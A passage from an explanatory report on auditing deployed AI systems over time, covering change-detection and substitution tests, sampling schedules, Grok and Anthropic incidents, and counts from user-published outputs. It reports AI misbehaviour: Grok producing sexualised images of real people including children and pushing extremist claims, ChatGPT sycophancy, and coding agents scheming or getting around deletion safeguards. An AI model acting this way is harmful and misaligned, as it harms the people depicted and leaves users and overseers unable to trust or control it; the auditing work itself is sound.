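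The team then monitored 189 commercial endpoints hourly for more than four months. For each endpoint, they compared every 24 samples with the adjacent 24. They flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. This strict rule produced 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 were in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and which users might expect to stay the same.

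These changes are still only suspected, because no company confirmed one. The researchers contacted four companies. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. The method can't distinguish a retrained model from new server software. In one case, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text attached to them changed, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens.

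The main limitation is access to log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned them.

### Inputs on the border

The same group's next method needs only the text of the reply. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for Border Inputs, prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied.

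A model gives each token a score and turns the scores into probabilities. For two tokens A and B at temperature T, the ratio of their probabilities is

p(A)/p(B) = e^((score of A − score of B)/T).

Suppose the words A and B have tied scores, and a small update raises A's score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, A's share of the answers rises from 50% to 50.25%, which would take a huge sample to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises from 50% to 99.995%, so a prompt that used to produce both words now produces almost only A. If A had started 5 points ahead of B, the model would have answered A practically every time both before and after the update. Low temperature therefore makes prompts with near-ties extremely sensitive to small updates but leaves other prompts almost useless for detecting them.

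Exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding and server noise create many. To find them, the researchers send each very short prompt three times at temperature zero and keep the prompts that get more than one answer, which are called Border Inputs. They searched 131 endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers, and found at least one Border Input on 78% of the endpoints.

The monitoring took place earlier, on 53 endpoints from a different list. Every day for 23 days, the team sent up to five Border Inputs to each endpoint, three times each, and compared the answers with 50 saved answers per prompt. Three replies to a single prompt are weak evidence, because a prompt with two equally likely answers gives the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time. The chance that five such prompts all do so is about 1 in 1,000. The researchers also required the difference to last at least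 four days, so they would have missed shorter changes.

They found eight changes. The public changelog of the provider Together AI confirms one of them, in which the company redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger one. This is better evidence than the earlier study had, but it is only one case. At the prices of the monitored endpoints, checking one endpoint every hour would cost about $0.52 a year.

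### When only some requests go elsewhere

A provider can also send a fraction of its requests to a cheaper model, leaving most replies genuine. Comparing averages is a poor way to catch this, because the genuine replies dilute the difference. Detection is harder still because even honest providers choose their own temperatures and default instructions, which makes their replies differ from those of the auditor's reference copy.

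Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, an October paper, use a property that distinguishes the two. An honest change of settings tends to shift all the replies a little, while substitution adds a few replies that the claimed model would have been very unlikely to write. The auditor runs her own copy of the claimed model and calculates how surprising each reply is to it:

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation.

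She then adjusts the temperature in the calculation until the z values balance around zero, which removes most of the shared shift. Next, she counts the replies whose z is still above 3. For one model and setting, more than 7 such replies out of 200 triggered an alarm. The researchers chose this threshold by simulating honest providers with many different settings and using the setting that produced the most false alarms.

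The test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 apparently honest endpoints. To measure detection, the researchers simulated substitution by mixing in replies from cheaper models. With 200 requests, 10% of them answered by the substitute, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and setting, whereas Model Equality Testing, calibrated to tolerate the same honest variation, caught none of the cases the researchers tried it on. But when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform and writing long replies, the test's detection rate never exceeded 7%, even when the substitute answered a quarter of the requests. The test also requires the claimed model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on GPT or Claude.

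Another October test avoids that requirement by comparing a suspect endpoint with a trusted one. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims*, ask both to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, since models differ in which options they favour. Five such prompts and 250 requests were enough to detect most complete substitutions among 16 models, for less than five cents per audit. A changed setting or hidden instruction could also trigger a detection when the model was the same. That would be a false alarm for a customer who wants to know which model she is paying for, but a correct detection for an auditor of a deployed system, who is studying the hidden instructions too.

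### The cost of looking often

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. An auditor who runs one every week on fresh data has about a 93% chance (1 − 0.95⁵²) of at least one false alarm in a year. With 189 endpoints and hourly data, a 5% threshold would have produced tens of thousands of false alarms, which helps explain why Chauvin's team set its threshold at 12 standard deviations.

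Adding new data to the old and checking the p-value each time causes the same problem. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that an auditor who does this indefinitely is certain to find a "significant" result eventually, even if the system never changes. She could divide the 5% threshold by the number of looks, which gives about 0.1% for each of 52 weekly looks. But then she has to fix the number of looks in advance, and each test loses power.

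A sequential test lets an auditor check for a change as often as she likes. It works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. She starts with 1 unit of evidence and multiplies it after each reply by a factor whose average is 1 if the claim is true. She raises the alarm when the product reaches 1/α, where α is the false-alarm rate she will accept, so the threshold is 20 for a rate of 5%.

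Suppose she knows that the refusal rate used to be 2% and wants to detect a rise to 4%. A refusal is twice as likely at 4%, so each one doubles her total. An answer is slightly less likely, so each one multiplies the total by 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98. If the rate is still 2%, the average factor is 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × 0.96/0.98 = 1, as required. With 13 refusals in 300 queries, her total would be about 22, and she could stop.

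The threshold works because the bets are fair when the system hasn't changed, so the auditor can't expect to profit from them. If an unchanged system had a 10% chance of ever taking her total from 1 to 20, she could stop at 20 and end with at least 2 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The chance is therefore at most 1 in 20, however often she checks the total.

If the rate has risen to 4%, this test needs about 400 queries on average to detect the change. That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 1,140 per wave, because here the auditor treats the old rate as known. The test's running total also shrinks during a long quiet period, so a later change takes longer to detect.

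*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a version that needs no guess about the new rate. It sends each prompt to the old and the new model, scores both replies for something like toxicity, and trains a small neural network on the earlier scores to place the next bet. The auditor can also set a tolerance so that small differences don't raise the alarm. With no tolerance, the test detected models whose safety training the researchers had deliberately removed, usually within hundreds of prompts, with a false-alarm rate below 5%. But the old model must still be available to answer new prompts, and old versions of closed commercial systems often aren't available.

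The approach also works for billing. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, used it to catch simulated providers that overstated how many tokens they had generated, within about 70 replies. Their auditor had the model's token probabilities, which few outsiders can get for a closed model.

Testing many behaviours at once makes false alarms more likely, just as testing on many dates does. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which one AI model reads about 20 pairs of replies from two models and describes how they differ. The system then checks that description on replies it has not used before, without revealing which model wrote them. Because it tests many descriptions, it applies a correction meant to keep false ones to about 5% of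 those it reports.

### A change for the worse?

An auditor learns the least about behaviour from the most sensitive detectors. A shift in the probabilities after the letter "x" shows that something has changed, but users may never notice the change. Even Model Equality Testing, which compares whole replies, tracked quality only loosely. On programming tasks, its measure of the distance between two versions explained about 39% of the variation in the gap in their accuracy. Some pairs were far apart on this measure because both versions failed in different ways, one with incorrect code and the other with gibberish.

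A cheap detector is therefore most useful for deciding when to run more expensive tests of particular behaviours. Kaplan's study shows how difficult such tests can be. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason in writing before it answers, on 6,000 medical answers, varying the share that was subtly harmful. He then measured how often each version declined resources or powers beyond what its task required. The table gives the change in that rate, in percentage points, relative to the same model trained only on correct advice.

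| Harmful share of the training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the 75% model was indistinguishable from the one trained on correct advice, and Kaplan estimated that any difference was at most 3 points either way. That estimate was accurate for answers given with reasoning on, but the same model was 30 points worse with reasoning off. It gave harmful advice on 2% of medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off. In a further experiment, 256 tokens of reasoning hid about four-fifths of the change at the 75% level.

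The written reasoning was about as well behaved as the answers, so the model apparently wasn't hiding bad intentions behind its answers. Kaplan suggests that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason first, or that reasoning gives its original safety training a chance to take effect. He hasn't tested these explanations directly.

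Averaging over many behaviours can also hide a change. In a preliminary run, the average score across seven kinds of behaviour didn't change significantly, but the self-interest score fell by about 18 points. Readings of the model's internal state, which outsiders can't take on a closed model, revealed the change that reasoning concealed. But training on correct advice had already moved the reading for power-seeking about twice as far as the harmful content later did, without making the model's answers more self-interested. Like the cheap detectors, the internal readings were sensitive to changes of every kind.

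Kaplan used two small models and caused the changes himself, so it's unclear how much of a change reasoning would hide in a larger model after an ordinary update. He advises testing with reasoning both on and off and reporting the setting. An auditor using an API can sometimes do this by changing one parameter, but a consumer app may automatically set how long the model reasons, and the auditor can then test only the settings the app uses.

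## How often must a system be sampled?

An auditor will miss a fault that begins and ends between two waves of sampling, however sensitive her test is. The chance of this depends mostly on how long the fault lasts and how far apart the waves are.

### Interval, chance and delay

Suppose a fault lasts L hours and waves come every D hours. If the fault is equally likely to start at any point between two waves, the chance that at least one wave falls inside it is

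P(hit) = L/D, or 1 if L is greater than D.

A fault that lasts 16 hours has a 67% chance (16/24) of coinciding with a daily round of sampling, but only a 9.5% chance (16/168) of coinciding with a weekly one.

A wave that falls inside a fault can still miss it. If the wave detects the fault with probability q, the chance of catching a short fault is q × L/D. With q at 50%, the daily schedule catches the 16-hour fault 33% of the time, and the weekly schedule catches it about 5% of the time. If k waves fall inside a longer fault and miss independently, the chance that at least one detects it is 1 − (1 − q)^k. With q at 20%, four weekly waves would catch a four-week fault 59% of the time, and 28 daily waves would almost always catch it.

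For a change that lasts, what matters is the delay. The next wave comes D/2 later on average and nearly D later at worst, and every miss adds another D:

average delay = D/2 + D × (1 − q)/q.

If each weekly wave has a 50% chance of detecting a change, detection takes an average of 3.5 + 7 = 10.5 days. If each daily wave has a 10% chance, it takes 0.5 + 9 = 9.5 days. A weak daily test can therefore detect a change as quickly as a much stronger weekly one. But at the same false-alarm rate per wave, the daily test raises seven times as many false alarms.

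### Three changes to Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to users in public on X. It misbehaved three times in 2025 after someone changed its hidden instructions or the code that supplies them. In February it briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, which an xAI co-founder blamed on an employee's unapproved edit, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025).

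At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, another unauthorised edit led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that this stopped within a few hours and many of the replies were deleted. If the behaviour lasted six hours, sampling once a day would have had a 25% chance of catching it, and sampling once a week less than a 4% chance. An auditor who checked the next day would have found Grok behaving normally and an incomplete record of its earlier replies.

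xAI gave exact times for the July episode, in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler". An update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July brought old instructions back into use, and it stayed live for 16 hours until the company disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The update changed how Grok interpreted users' posts on X. Questions sent through xAI's API would therefore probably have shown nothing wrong, even if an auditor had sent them every minute.

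### Faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's faults lasted longer. The table shows the chance of at least one sampling wave occurring during each fault, with the July episode at Grok for comparison.

| Fault | Length | Daily waves | Weekly waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's old instructions, July 2025 | 16 hours | 67% | 10% |
| Corrupted output, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, August 2025 | 56.5 hours | 100% | 34% |
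| Limits on answer length, Claude Code, April 2026 | about 4 days | 100% | 57% |
| Compiler fault, Claude Haiku 3.5, August–September 2025 | at least 10 days | 100% | 100% |
| Requests sent to the wrong servers, Claude Sonnet 4, August–September 2025 | about 30 days | 100% | 100% |

The 56.5 hours come from Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, and the dates of the two longest faults come from Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025). Even a weekly auditor would have run several waves during the Sonnet 4 fault, but she would have had trouble detecting it at first because it affected so few requests. It began on 5 August with about 0.8% of requests, according to a summary of Anthropic's report, *A postmortem of three recent issues*. A change in how the company spread traffic between servers made the fault worse from 29 August, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet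 4 requests (InfoQ, 2025).

Suppose the model normally fails 2% of an auditor's questions and every request that reaches a wrong server fails. The sample-size formula for comparing two rates then gives about 6,000 queries per wave to detect the fault at its early level, but only about 50 at its peak. Both figures are optimistic, because a wrong server could still return a good answer. The formula also requires failures to be independent, and these were not. Once a user's request had reached a wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too, so one account could have many failures or none. An auditor can reduce this problem by spreading her queries over many sessions.

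Anthropic did not open an incident until early September. It thanked users for the detailed reports that helped it find the faults. The reports had been confusing because three faults with different symptoms overlapped on different kinds of hardware.

Three more faults followed in spring 2026 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to a lower default for how long the model reasons (4 March to 7 April), a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning (26 March to 10 April), and a new hidden instruction to keep answers short (16 to 20 April). None of these affected the API, so a panel sent through it would have missed all three, however often it was run. The deletion bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a script that opened a fresh session for every question would have missed it even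 in Claude Code.

The instruction to be brief passed several weeks of Anthropic's internal testing, but one test in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 77% takes about 2,900 independent queries per wave, and an outsider would have had four days to send them.

### More waves, more questions or more repeats

An auditor with a fixed budget has to choose between frequent waves and large ones. The next table shows three ways to spend 1,200 queries every four weeks. The third column gives the failure rate that a single wave has 80% power to distinguish from a normal rate of 2%.

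| Schedule | Queries per wave | Detectable failure rate | Average wait for a wave | Chance of meeting a 16-hour fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every four weeks | 1,200 | 4% | 14 days | 2% |
| Weekly | 300 | 7% | 3.5 days | 10% |
| Daily | 43 | 20% | 12 hours | 67% |

The daily schedule loses less than it appears to in the third column, because the auditor can also pool her waves. Seven daily waves contain as many queries as one weekly wave, so together they can reveal a small lasting change, and each one can still catch a large, brief fault. She has to allow for the extra tests. The pooled sample is also only as informative as the weekly one if she asks different questions each day, perhaps repeating the set every week. Large, infrequent waves make more sense when each wave requires a lot of setup, such as creating and training new accounts.

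Within a wave, new questions usually help more than repeats, which reduce only the noise in the model's replies. If a wave has Q questions with R replies each, the variance of the estimated average change is roughly

a/Q + b/(Q × R),

where a is the variance between questions in how much they change and b is the variance due to chance in a single reply. Suppose the corresponding standard deviations are 20 and 40 percentage points, and the auditor can afford 50 replies. One question asked 50 times gives a standard error of 21 points. Five questions asked ten times give 11 points, and 50 questions asked once give 6. In their experiments with Border Inputs, Chauvin and colleagues likewise found that five prompts sampled ten times each detected changes better than one prompt sampled 50 times. Repeats are still necessary for a claim about one particular question, such as whether a model now refuses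 a certain page about abortion.

### A small daily test

*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) presents a test small enough to run every day. It has about 105 everyday tasks with fixed answers, such as naming a bird in a photograph, counting the clothes in a wardrobe or finding the shortest route on a transit map. A script sends the tasks through APIs to 16 models at 2 a.m. Eastern time, without web search, and marks an answer correct only if it matches exactly. A full run costs about $50, or $18,000 a year if every model ran daily, so the researchers test five of the more expensive models less often. An earlier project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, according to Chauvin and colleagues.

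Between 17 and 31 August 2026, every model's score fluctuated from day to day, and some models repeatedly swapped ranks. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that models may improve and get worse after release, but noise could explain much of the fluctuation. If a model had an independent 70% chance of passing each of 105 tasks, its daily score would have a standard error of about 4.5 points. The real noise is probably smaller, since a model may pass or fail many of the same tasks every day. Still, the two leaders, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, averaged 73% and 72%, so they could easily swap places without either model changing. A null test, with two runs on the same day, would help show how much of the fluctuation is noise.

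The most suggestive trial result is a slight fall in GPT-5.6 Sol's score between 26 and 27 July. On 29 July, OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after release. The timing fits, but a slight fall on one day is weak evidence, and GardenBench now tests the model less often.

### A cheap alarm and an expensive study

In a two-stage design, the auditor runs a cheap test often and the full panel only when that test detects a possible change. Chauvin and colleagues propose their hourly log-probability tracking for the first stage. They found 37 suspected changes in 42.8 endpoint-years of observation, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, an auditor following ten endpoints would run the full panel about nine times a year, compared with 520 times if she ran it on every endpoint weekly.

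The design can find only faults that the alarm can detect. Chauvin's test compares 24 hourly samples with the next 24, so a three-hour fault affects only an eighth of one window and may not trigger the alarm. An alarm on the API would also have missed all three faults in Claude Code. An auditor can partly cover these gaps by occasionally running the full panel without an alarm.

### Fixed, random and event-triggered schedules

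Testing at the same hour every day keeps ordinary daily variation out of the comparison. Even spacing also gives the best chance that a wave falls during a single fault that could start at any time. With one wave every 24 hours, the chance is 67% for a 16-hour fault. If the auditor chose her times completely at random, averaging one wave a day, it would drop to 49%, because some waves would bunch together and leave long gaps.

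But some faults recur at the same time each day. Chauvin and colleagues mention that a provider might switch to lighter models when traffic is heavy. If this happened from 5 to 8 p.m. every day, a daily test at 2 a.m. would never find it. One wave at a random time each day would have a 3/24 chance of falling within those hours on any given day, and a 98% chance of doing so at least once in 30 days. This compromise only slightly lowers the chance of sampling during a one-time fault, which is still 62% for the 16-hour fault. It also makes the schedule harder for the audited company to predict.

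Testing at the same hour each day can also miss a brief change. GardenBench runs at 2 a.m. Eastern time, which is 11 p.m. in California. A daily test of Grok at that hour would have begun at about the moment the July update went live, and the next would have come about eight hours after xAI disabled the bot.

Auditors can also run an extra wave after an event, such as a new release, a notice on a company's status page or a burst of complaints. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, analysed a related problem, in which a monitor sees all of a model's inputs for free but pays to check whether an answer is wrong. If the monitor decides when to check only from the results of earlier checks, the worst-case delay, counted in answers, is at least roughly

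log A/h + 1/b.

Here b is the share of answers that the monitor checks in normal times, A increases as the monitor limits false alarms more strictly, and h measures how easy it is to tell the new error rate from the highest acceptable one. If the highest acceptable rate is 5%, the new rate is 10% and A is 1,000, the monitor needs about 330 answers to gather the evidence. Checking 1% of answers in normal times adds a wait of up to 100 more answers.

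When a harmful change also shifts the inputs, the monitor can start checking intensively when it detects that shift, which removes most of the wait. In Cao's experiments, however, harmless shifts also set off this trigger, and the monitor then checked almost every answer. The trigger doesn't help if the inputs stay the same, so Cao adds a fallback that uses only past checks.

An outside auditor can't see other people's inputs, but she can use release notes and complaints as triggers for extra waves of sampling. These triggers have similar weaknesses. She will spend money testing harmless releases, and some faults will come with no announcement. Public notices can also come late. Anthropic opened its incident about a month after the Sonnet 4 fault began. She still needs regular waves, partly to have earlier answers for comparison. She should exclude the extra waves when she estimates how often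 the system misbehaves, because they come disproportionately from bad periods.

### How long does a finding stay valid?

*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) repeated two earlier sock-puppet audits, more than three and a half years after the older one. The audits had tested how location, watching time, likes and follows affect the For You feed. In each scenario, the researchers ran two accounts at once that differed in one of these factors, usually for four sessions of 250 videos, about a day apart.

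The replication took roughly nine person-months. One earlier team's code lacked essential parts, and the link to the other team's code no longer worked. The papers left out details such as how long a puppet should watch a video. One audit had followed a sports event that was long over, so the new team had to choose other interests. TikTok had added more advertisements and livestreams, and it changed the structure of its web pages several times even during the replication. It banned five accounts before their runs were complete and 15 more afterwards, and in Italy it banned accounts so quickly that the audit was impossible.

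Some results also differed. The earlier audits had found that following a creator affected the feed most, whereas Mosnar and colleagues found that watching videos did. The earlier audits had also found little extra effect from watching more than 75% of a video, but the new one found a strong effect when puppets watched videos four times over. The share of recommended videos that matched the puppet's interests was similar, at about 36%, which is within the earlier range of 30% to 50%.

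These differences don't establish that TikTok changed its algorithm. The videos, the puppets' interests and parts of the method had also changed, and the choice of similarity measure alone could alter the conclusion. When the researchers requested their accounts' data from TikTok, most of the likes and follows were missing, apparently because the web version doesn't register them properly, so the recommender may never have received the signals that seemed to have weakened. If auditors had repeated the study every month, they could have dealt with these changes one at a time and checked each correction against the previous month's results. When Mosnar's team ran some scenarios twice within a short period, the results did not differ significantly.

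How often a system changes gives a rough idea of how long a finding will last. If changes arrive at random at an average rate of λ per year, the chance of none in t years is e^(−λt). At the 0.86 changes per year that Chauvin's team observed, an endpoint has a 93% chance of going a month without a change and a 50% chance of going about ten months. For Fireworks, the company with the highest rate, the chance falls to 50% in less than four months.

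Not every change affects a given finding, but Chauvin's strict threshold also missed small changes. The average also combines stable endpoints with unstable ones. Consumer apps may change faster than API endpoints, since three of the services Vasilyev followed changed within one month. A finding about such an app may need rechecking every few weeks and after each announced update.

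## What can be learned from outputs that users publish or donate?

Outputs that users saved or published during a fault let an auditor study it after it has ended, even if she never thought to test for it. But she doesn't choose who is in the sample, so she has to work out how the people and conversations in it differ from those left out.

### Where the outputs come from

Auditors have five main sources.

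| Source | Who is in the sample | Who or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's public replies on a social network | People willing to ask in front of others | Users of the private app or website, and posts that someone deleted before collection |
| Shared conversation links in a web archive | People who pressed "share" and whose link the archive found | Everyone who kept their conversations private |
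| Browser panels | People who let a research firm record what their browser shows | People who refuse, and usually anything seen in a phone app |
| Data donation | People who download their own history and hand it over | People without the time, skill or trust, and chats that donors deleted or held back |
| Released chat datasets | Users of whichever service kept the records | Most users of the mainstream products |

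An auditor who runs a panel or a donation drive recruits the participants, so she can ask their age and count how many people refused. She can't do either with public posts. A panel records only what happens after a member joins, whereas a donated history can go back years. But the history contains only what the platform puts in the file, as Mosnar's team found with TikTok.

The Allen Institute for AI released WildChat, a dataset of a million conversations it collected by offering free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to keep the chats. Willison, in *What do people really ask chatbots?*, writes that two *Washington Post* reporters classified a random sample of 458 queries. They put 21% under creative writing and role play, 18% under homework and 7% under coding. The homework figure has a sampling error of about 3.5 points either way, which doesn't account for the possibility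 that a free service attracted a higher proportion of students than ChatGPT itself.

### How many sexualised images did Grok make?

X users can reply to anyone's photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok posts the result publicly. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress women and children or put them in bikinis. In the *New York Times* article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

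The Center for Countering Digital Hate, the group behind *Fake Friend*, estimated how many of the images were sexualised. Grok posted 4.6 million images publicly on X over 11 days, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). The Center drew 20,000 of these at random and used AI to help label them. An image counted as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual.

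The sample contained 12,995 sexualised images, 101 of which probably showed children, according to the Center's table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. To get totals, the Center multiplied each share by the number of images in the frame:

all sexualised images: 12,995/20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million

those of children: 101/20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300.

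Each sampled image therefore represents about 231 posted ones. The sampling error in the larger total is small, only about 30,000 images either way. The estimate for children is based on 101 cases, so its range is proportionally much wider, from about 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse on X, but 23,000 is near the middle of the range. The Center's rule also included swimwear, so some of these images may not meet a legal definition of abuse material.

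Labelling errors could matter more than chance. *Industrial-Scale Abuse* (2026), an article on the news site Creati.ai, gives the classifier's F1 score as 95%. This score combines precision (the share of flagged images that really are sexualised) with recall (the share of sexualised images that the classifier flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An F1 score of 95% is compatible with different true totals. If precision and recall are both 95%, the false alarms and misses cancel out and the estimated total is right. The true total would be about 2.7 million if recall were perfect and precision were 90.5%, and about 3.3 million if those figures were reversed. Labelling errors could therefore shift the total by about ten times as much as chance.

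The label also doesn't show whether the person in the picture was real or had agreed to the image. A swimsuit picture that a woman asked Grok to make of herself counts the same as one a stranger made by altering her photograph. AFP reported that the Center did not say how many of the images were non-consensual.

AI Forensics, a European non-profit, had published a smaller study, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), on 5 January. Bouchaud collected 20,000 of Grok's images and 50,000 posts mentioning Grok, all from 25 December to 1 January. Bouchaud did not filter by content, but also did not describe the sample as random or use it to estimate a total. Bouchaud used one of Google's Gemini models to classify the images, and it labelled 53% of them as showing a person in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and reported that they confirmed the percentages,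 though a check that small has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. The 20,000 images also came from only 8,500 users, so they provide less information than 20,000 images from separate users would.

Gemini classified 2% of the images as showing someone aged 18 or younger. Bouchaud checked these by hand and found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the sample. In the Center's sample, 0.5% were sexualised images of children, but the two groups used different rules, and the period Bouchaud studied ended just as the surge began.

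| Study | Period of the labelled images | Images labelled | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December – 1 January | 20,000 | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | at least 41%, or 1.8 million in nine days |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December – 8 January | 20,000 | Sexualised images of anyone | 65%, or 3.0 million in 11 days |

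Hourly rates differed far more. The Center's total works out to about 11,400 sexualised images an hour. The researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 an hour over a single day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The company Copyleaks estimated about one a minute, or 60 an hour, according to Indicator, a publication about online deception. Grok's output changed sharply from day to day, but a difference of more than a hundredfold is probably also due to differences in what each group collected and counted.

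All these counts leave out pictures that people made privately in Grok's app or on its website, as well as posts deleted before collection. By 15 January, only 29 of the Center's 101 images of children were still public, according to the Scottish magazine Holyrood, so an auditor who began collecting that day would have missed most of them.

X limited Grok's image generation on the platform to paying users on 8 January. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The Center published its estimate on 22 January, so the estimate cannot have caused either step. X and xAI did not respond to the *Times*, and xAI sent AFP an automated reply. Musk had sued the Center in 2023 over an earlier collection of data from X. AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, reports that X blocked the group's research on sexualised images (Marsh,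 in *Sexualized images on X*).

Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had opened investigations before the estimates appeared. By October the British regulator, Ofcom, was deciding whether X had met its legal duties on illegal content (The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026). The European Commission's investigation was still open in early December, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle points out that X's three annual risk reports under EU law never assessed Grok, even though it was part of the platform, and this omission makes outside counts more important.

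### ChatGPT conversations in a web archive

ChatGPT conversations are normally private, but users can create public links to them, and the Internet Archive has saved many of the linked pages. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Has Problems Saying No* reports on a 2025 *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 of these conversations. The newspaper found that ChatGPT began about 17,500 answers with a word like "yes" or "correct", roughly ten times as many as it began with a word like "no" or "wrong". It took this as evidence of sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear.

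The ratio alone is weak evidence for that, because "yes" is the right answer when the user is right. Individual conversations are more convincing. In one, a user hinted at a link between Google's parent company, the film *Monsters, Inc.* and a plan for global domination, and ChatGPT supplied a matching conspiracy theory. The conversation shows that ChatGPT could do this, but not how often it did, since people may be especially likely to share bizarre answers.

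The *Post* also found that people discussed their emotions in about 10% of conversations, whereas OpenAI had reported a figure below 3%. Gizmodo suggests that different methods or self-selection could explain the gap. OpenAI's figure is a share of messages rather than conversations, so both figures could be right even if the people who shared their conversations were typical users. For example, if 10% of conversations touch on emotions, and 30% of the messages in those conversations do, then 3% of all messages do, provided that conversations are about equally long.

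### Are agents disobeying more often?

An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as editing files or sending e-mails, as well as answering questions. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study from the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, used public posts to look for agents and chatbots that acted against their users' wishes. It focused on scheming, defined as the covert pursuit of goals that developers or users didn't intend, but also counted related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction.

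They searched X for posts that combined terms for AI with terms for scheming and included either a screenshot or a link to a shared conversation. After a first screening, they scored each report out of 9, kept those with at least 5, and merged duplicates. From more than 183,420 transcripts posted between October 2025 and March 2026, they identified 698 incidents. In some, coding agents got around safeguards against deleting files, and users lost important work.

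Outputs that users publish or donate are good evidence that a behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because a few authentic transcripts are enough to show it. Shared chat links are hard to fake. Screenshots are easier to fake or crop, but they can show agents working outside a chat window.

The number of incidents depends heavily on the definition and the search. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists only 44 cases in its catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. Automated collection can also count things that aren't incidents. The OECD's incident monitor created an entry for news of the Centre's study, titled *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026). The entry summarises nearly 700 cases as a single event.

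The most worrying result is the trend. The monthly count was 4.9 times as high in the last month of the study as in the first, and it has continued to rise. The Centre's Loss of Control Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double the number in June, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). The exact figures were 306 and 158, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report. If the incidents are independent, the difference of 148 is nearly seven standard deviations from zero, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But several other things could have changed:

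recorded incidents = uses of AI × incidents per use × share that users post × share that the search finds.

Shaffer Shane and his co-authors compared their 4.9-fold rise with posts that discussed scheming, which rose only 1.7-fold. Growing interest in the subject therefore probably doesn't explain the whole increase. But the remaining factor of about 2.9 (4.9 divided by 1.7) could be explained if people used agents 2.9 times as much by March, without any change in how often an agent misbehaves. The Observatory warns that its counts depend on how widely people use AI and how willing they are to report problems, according to InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

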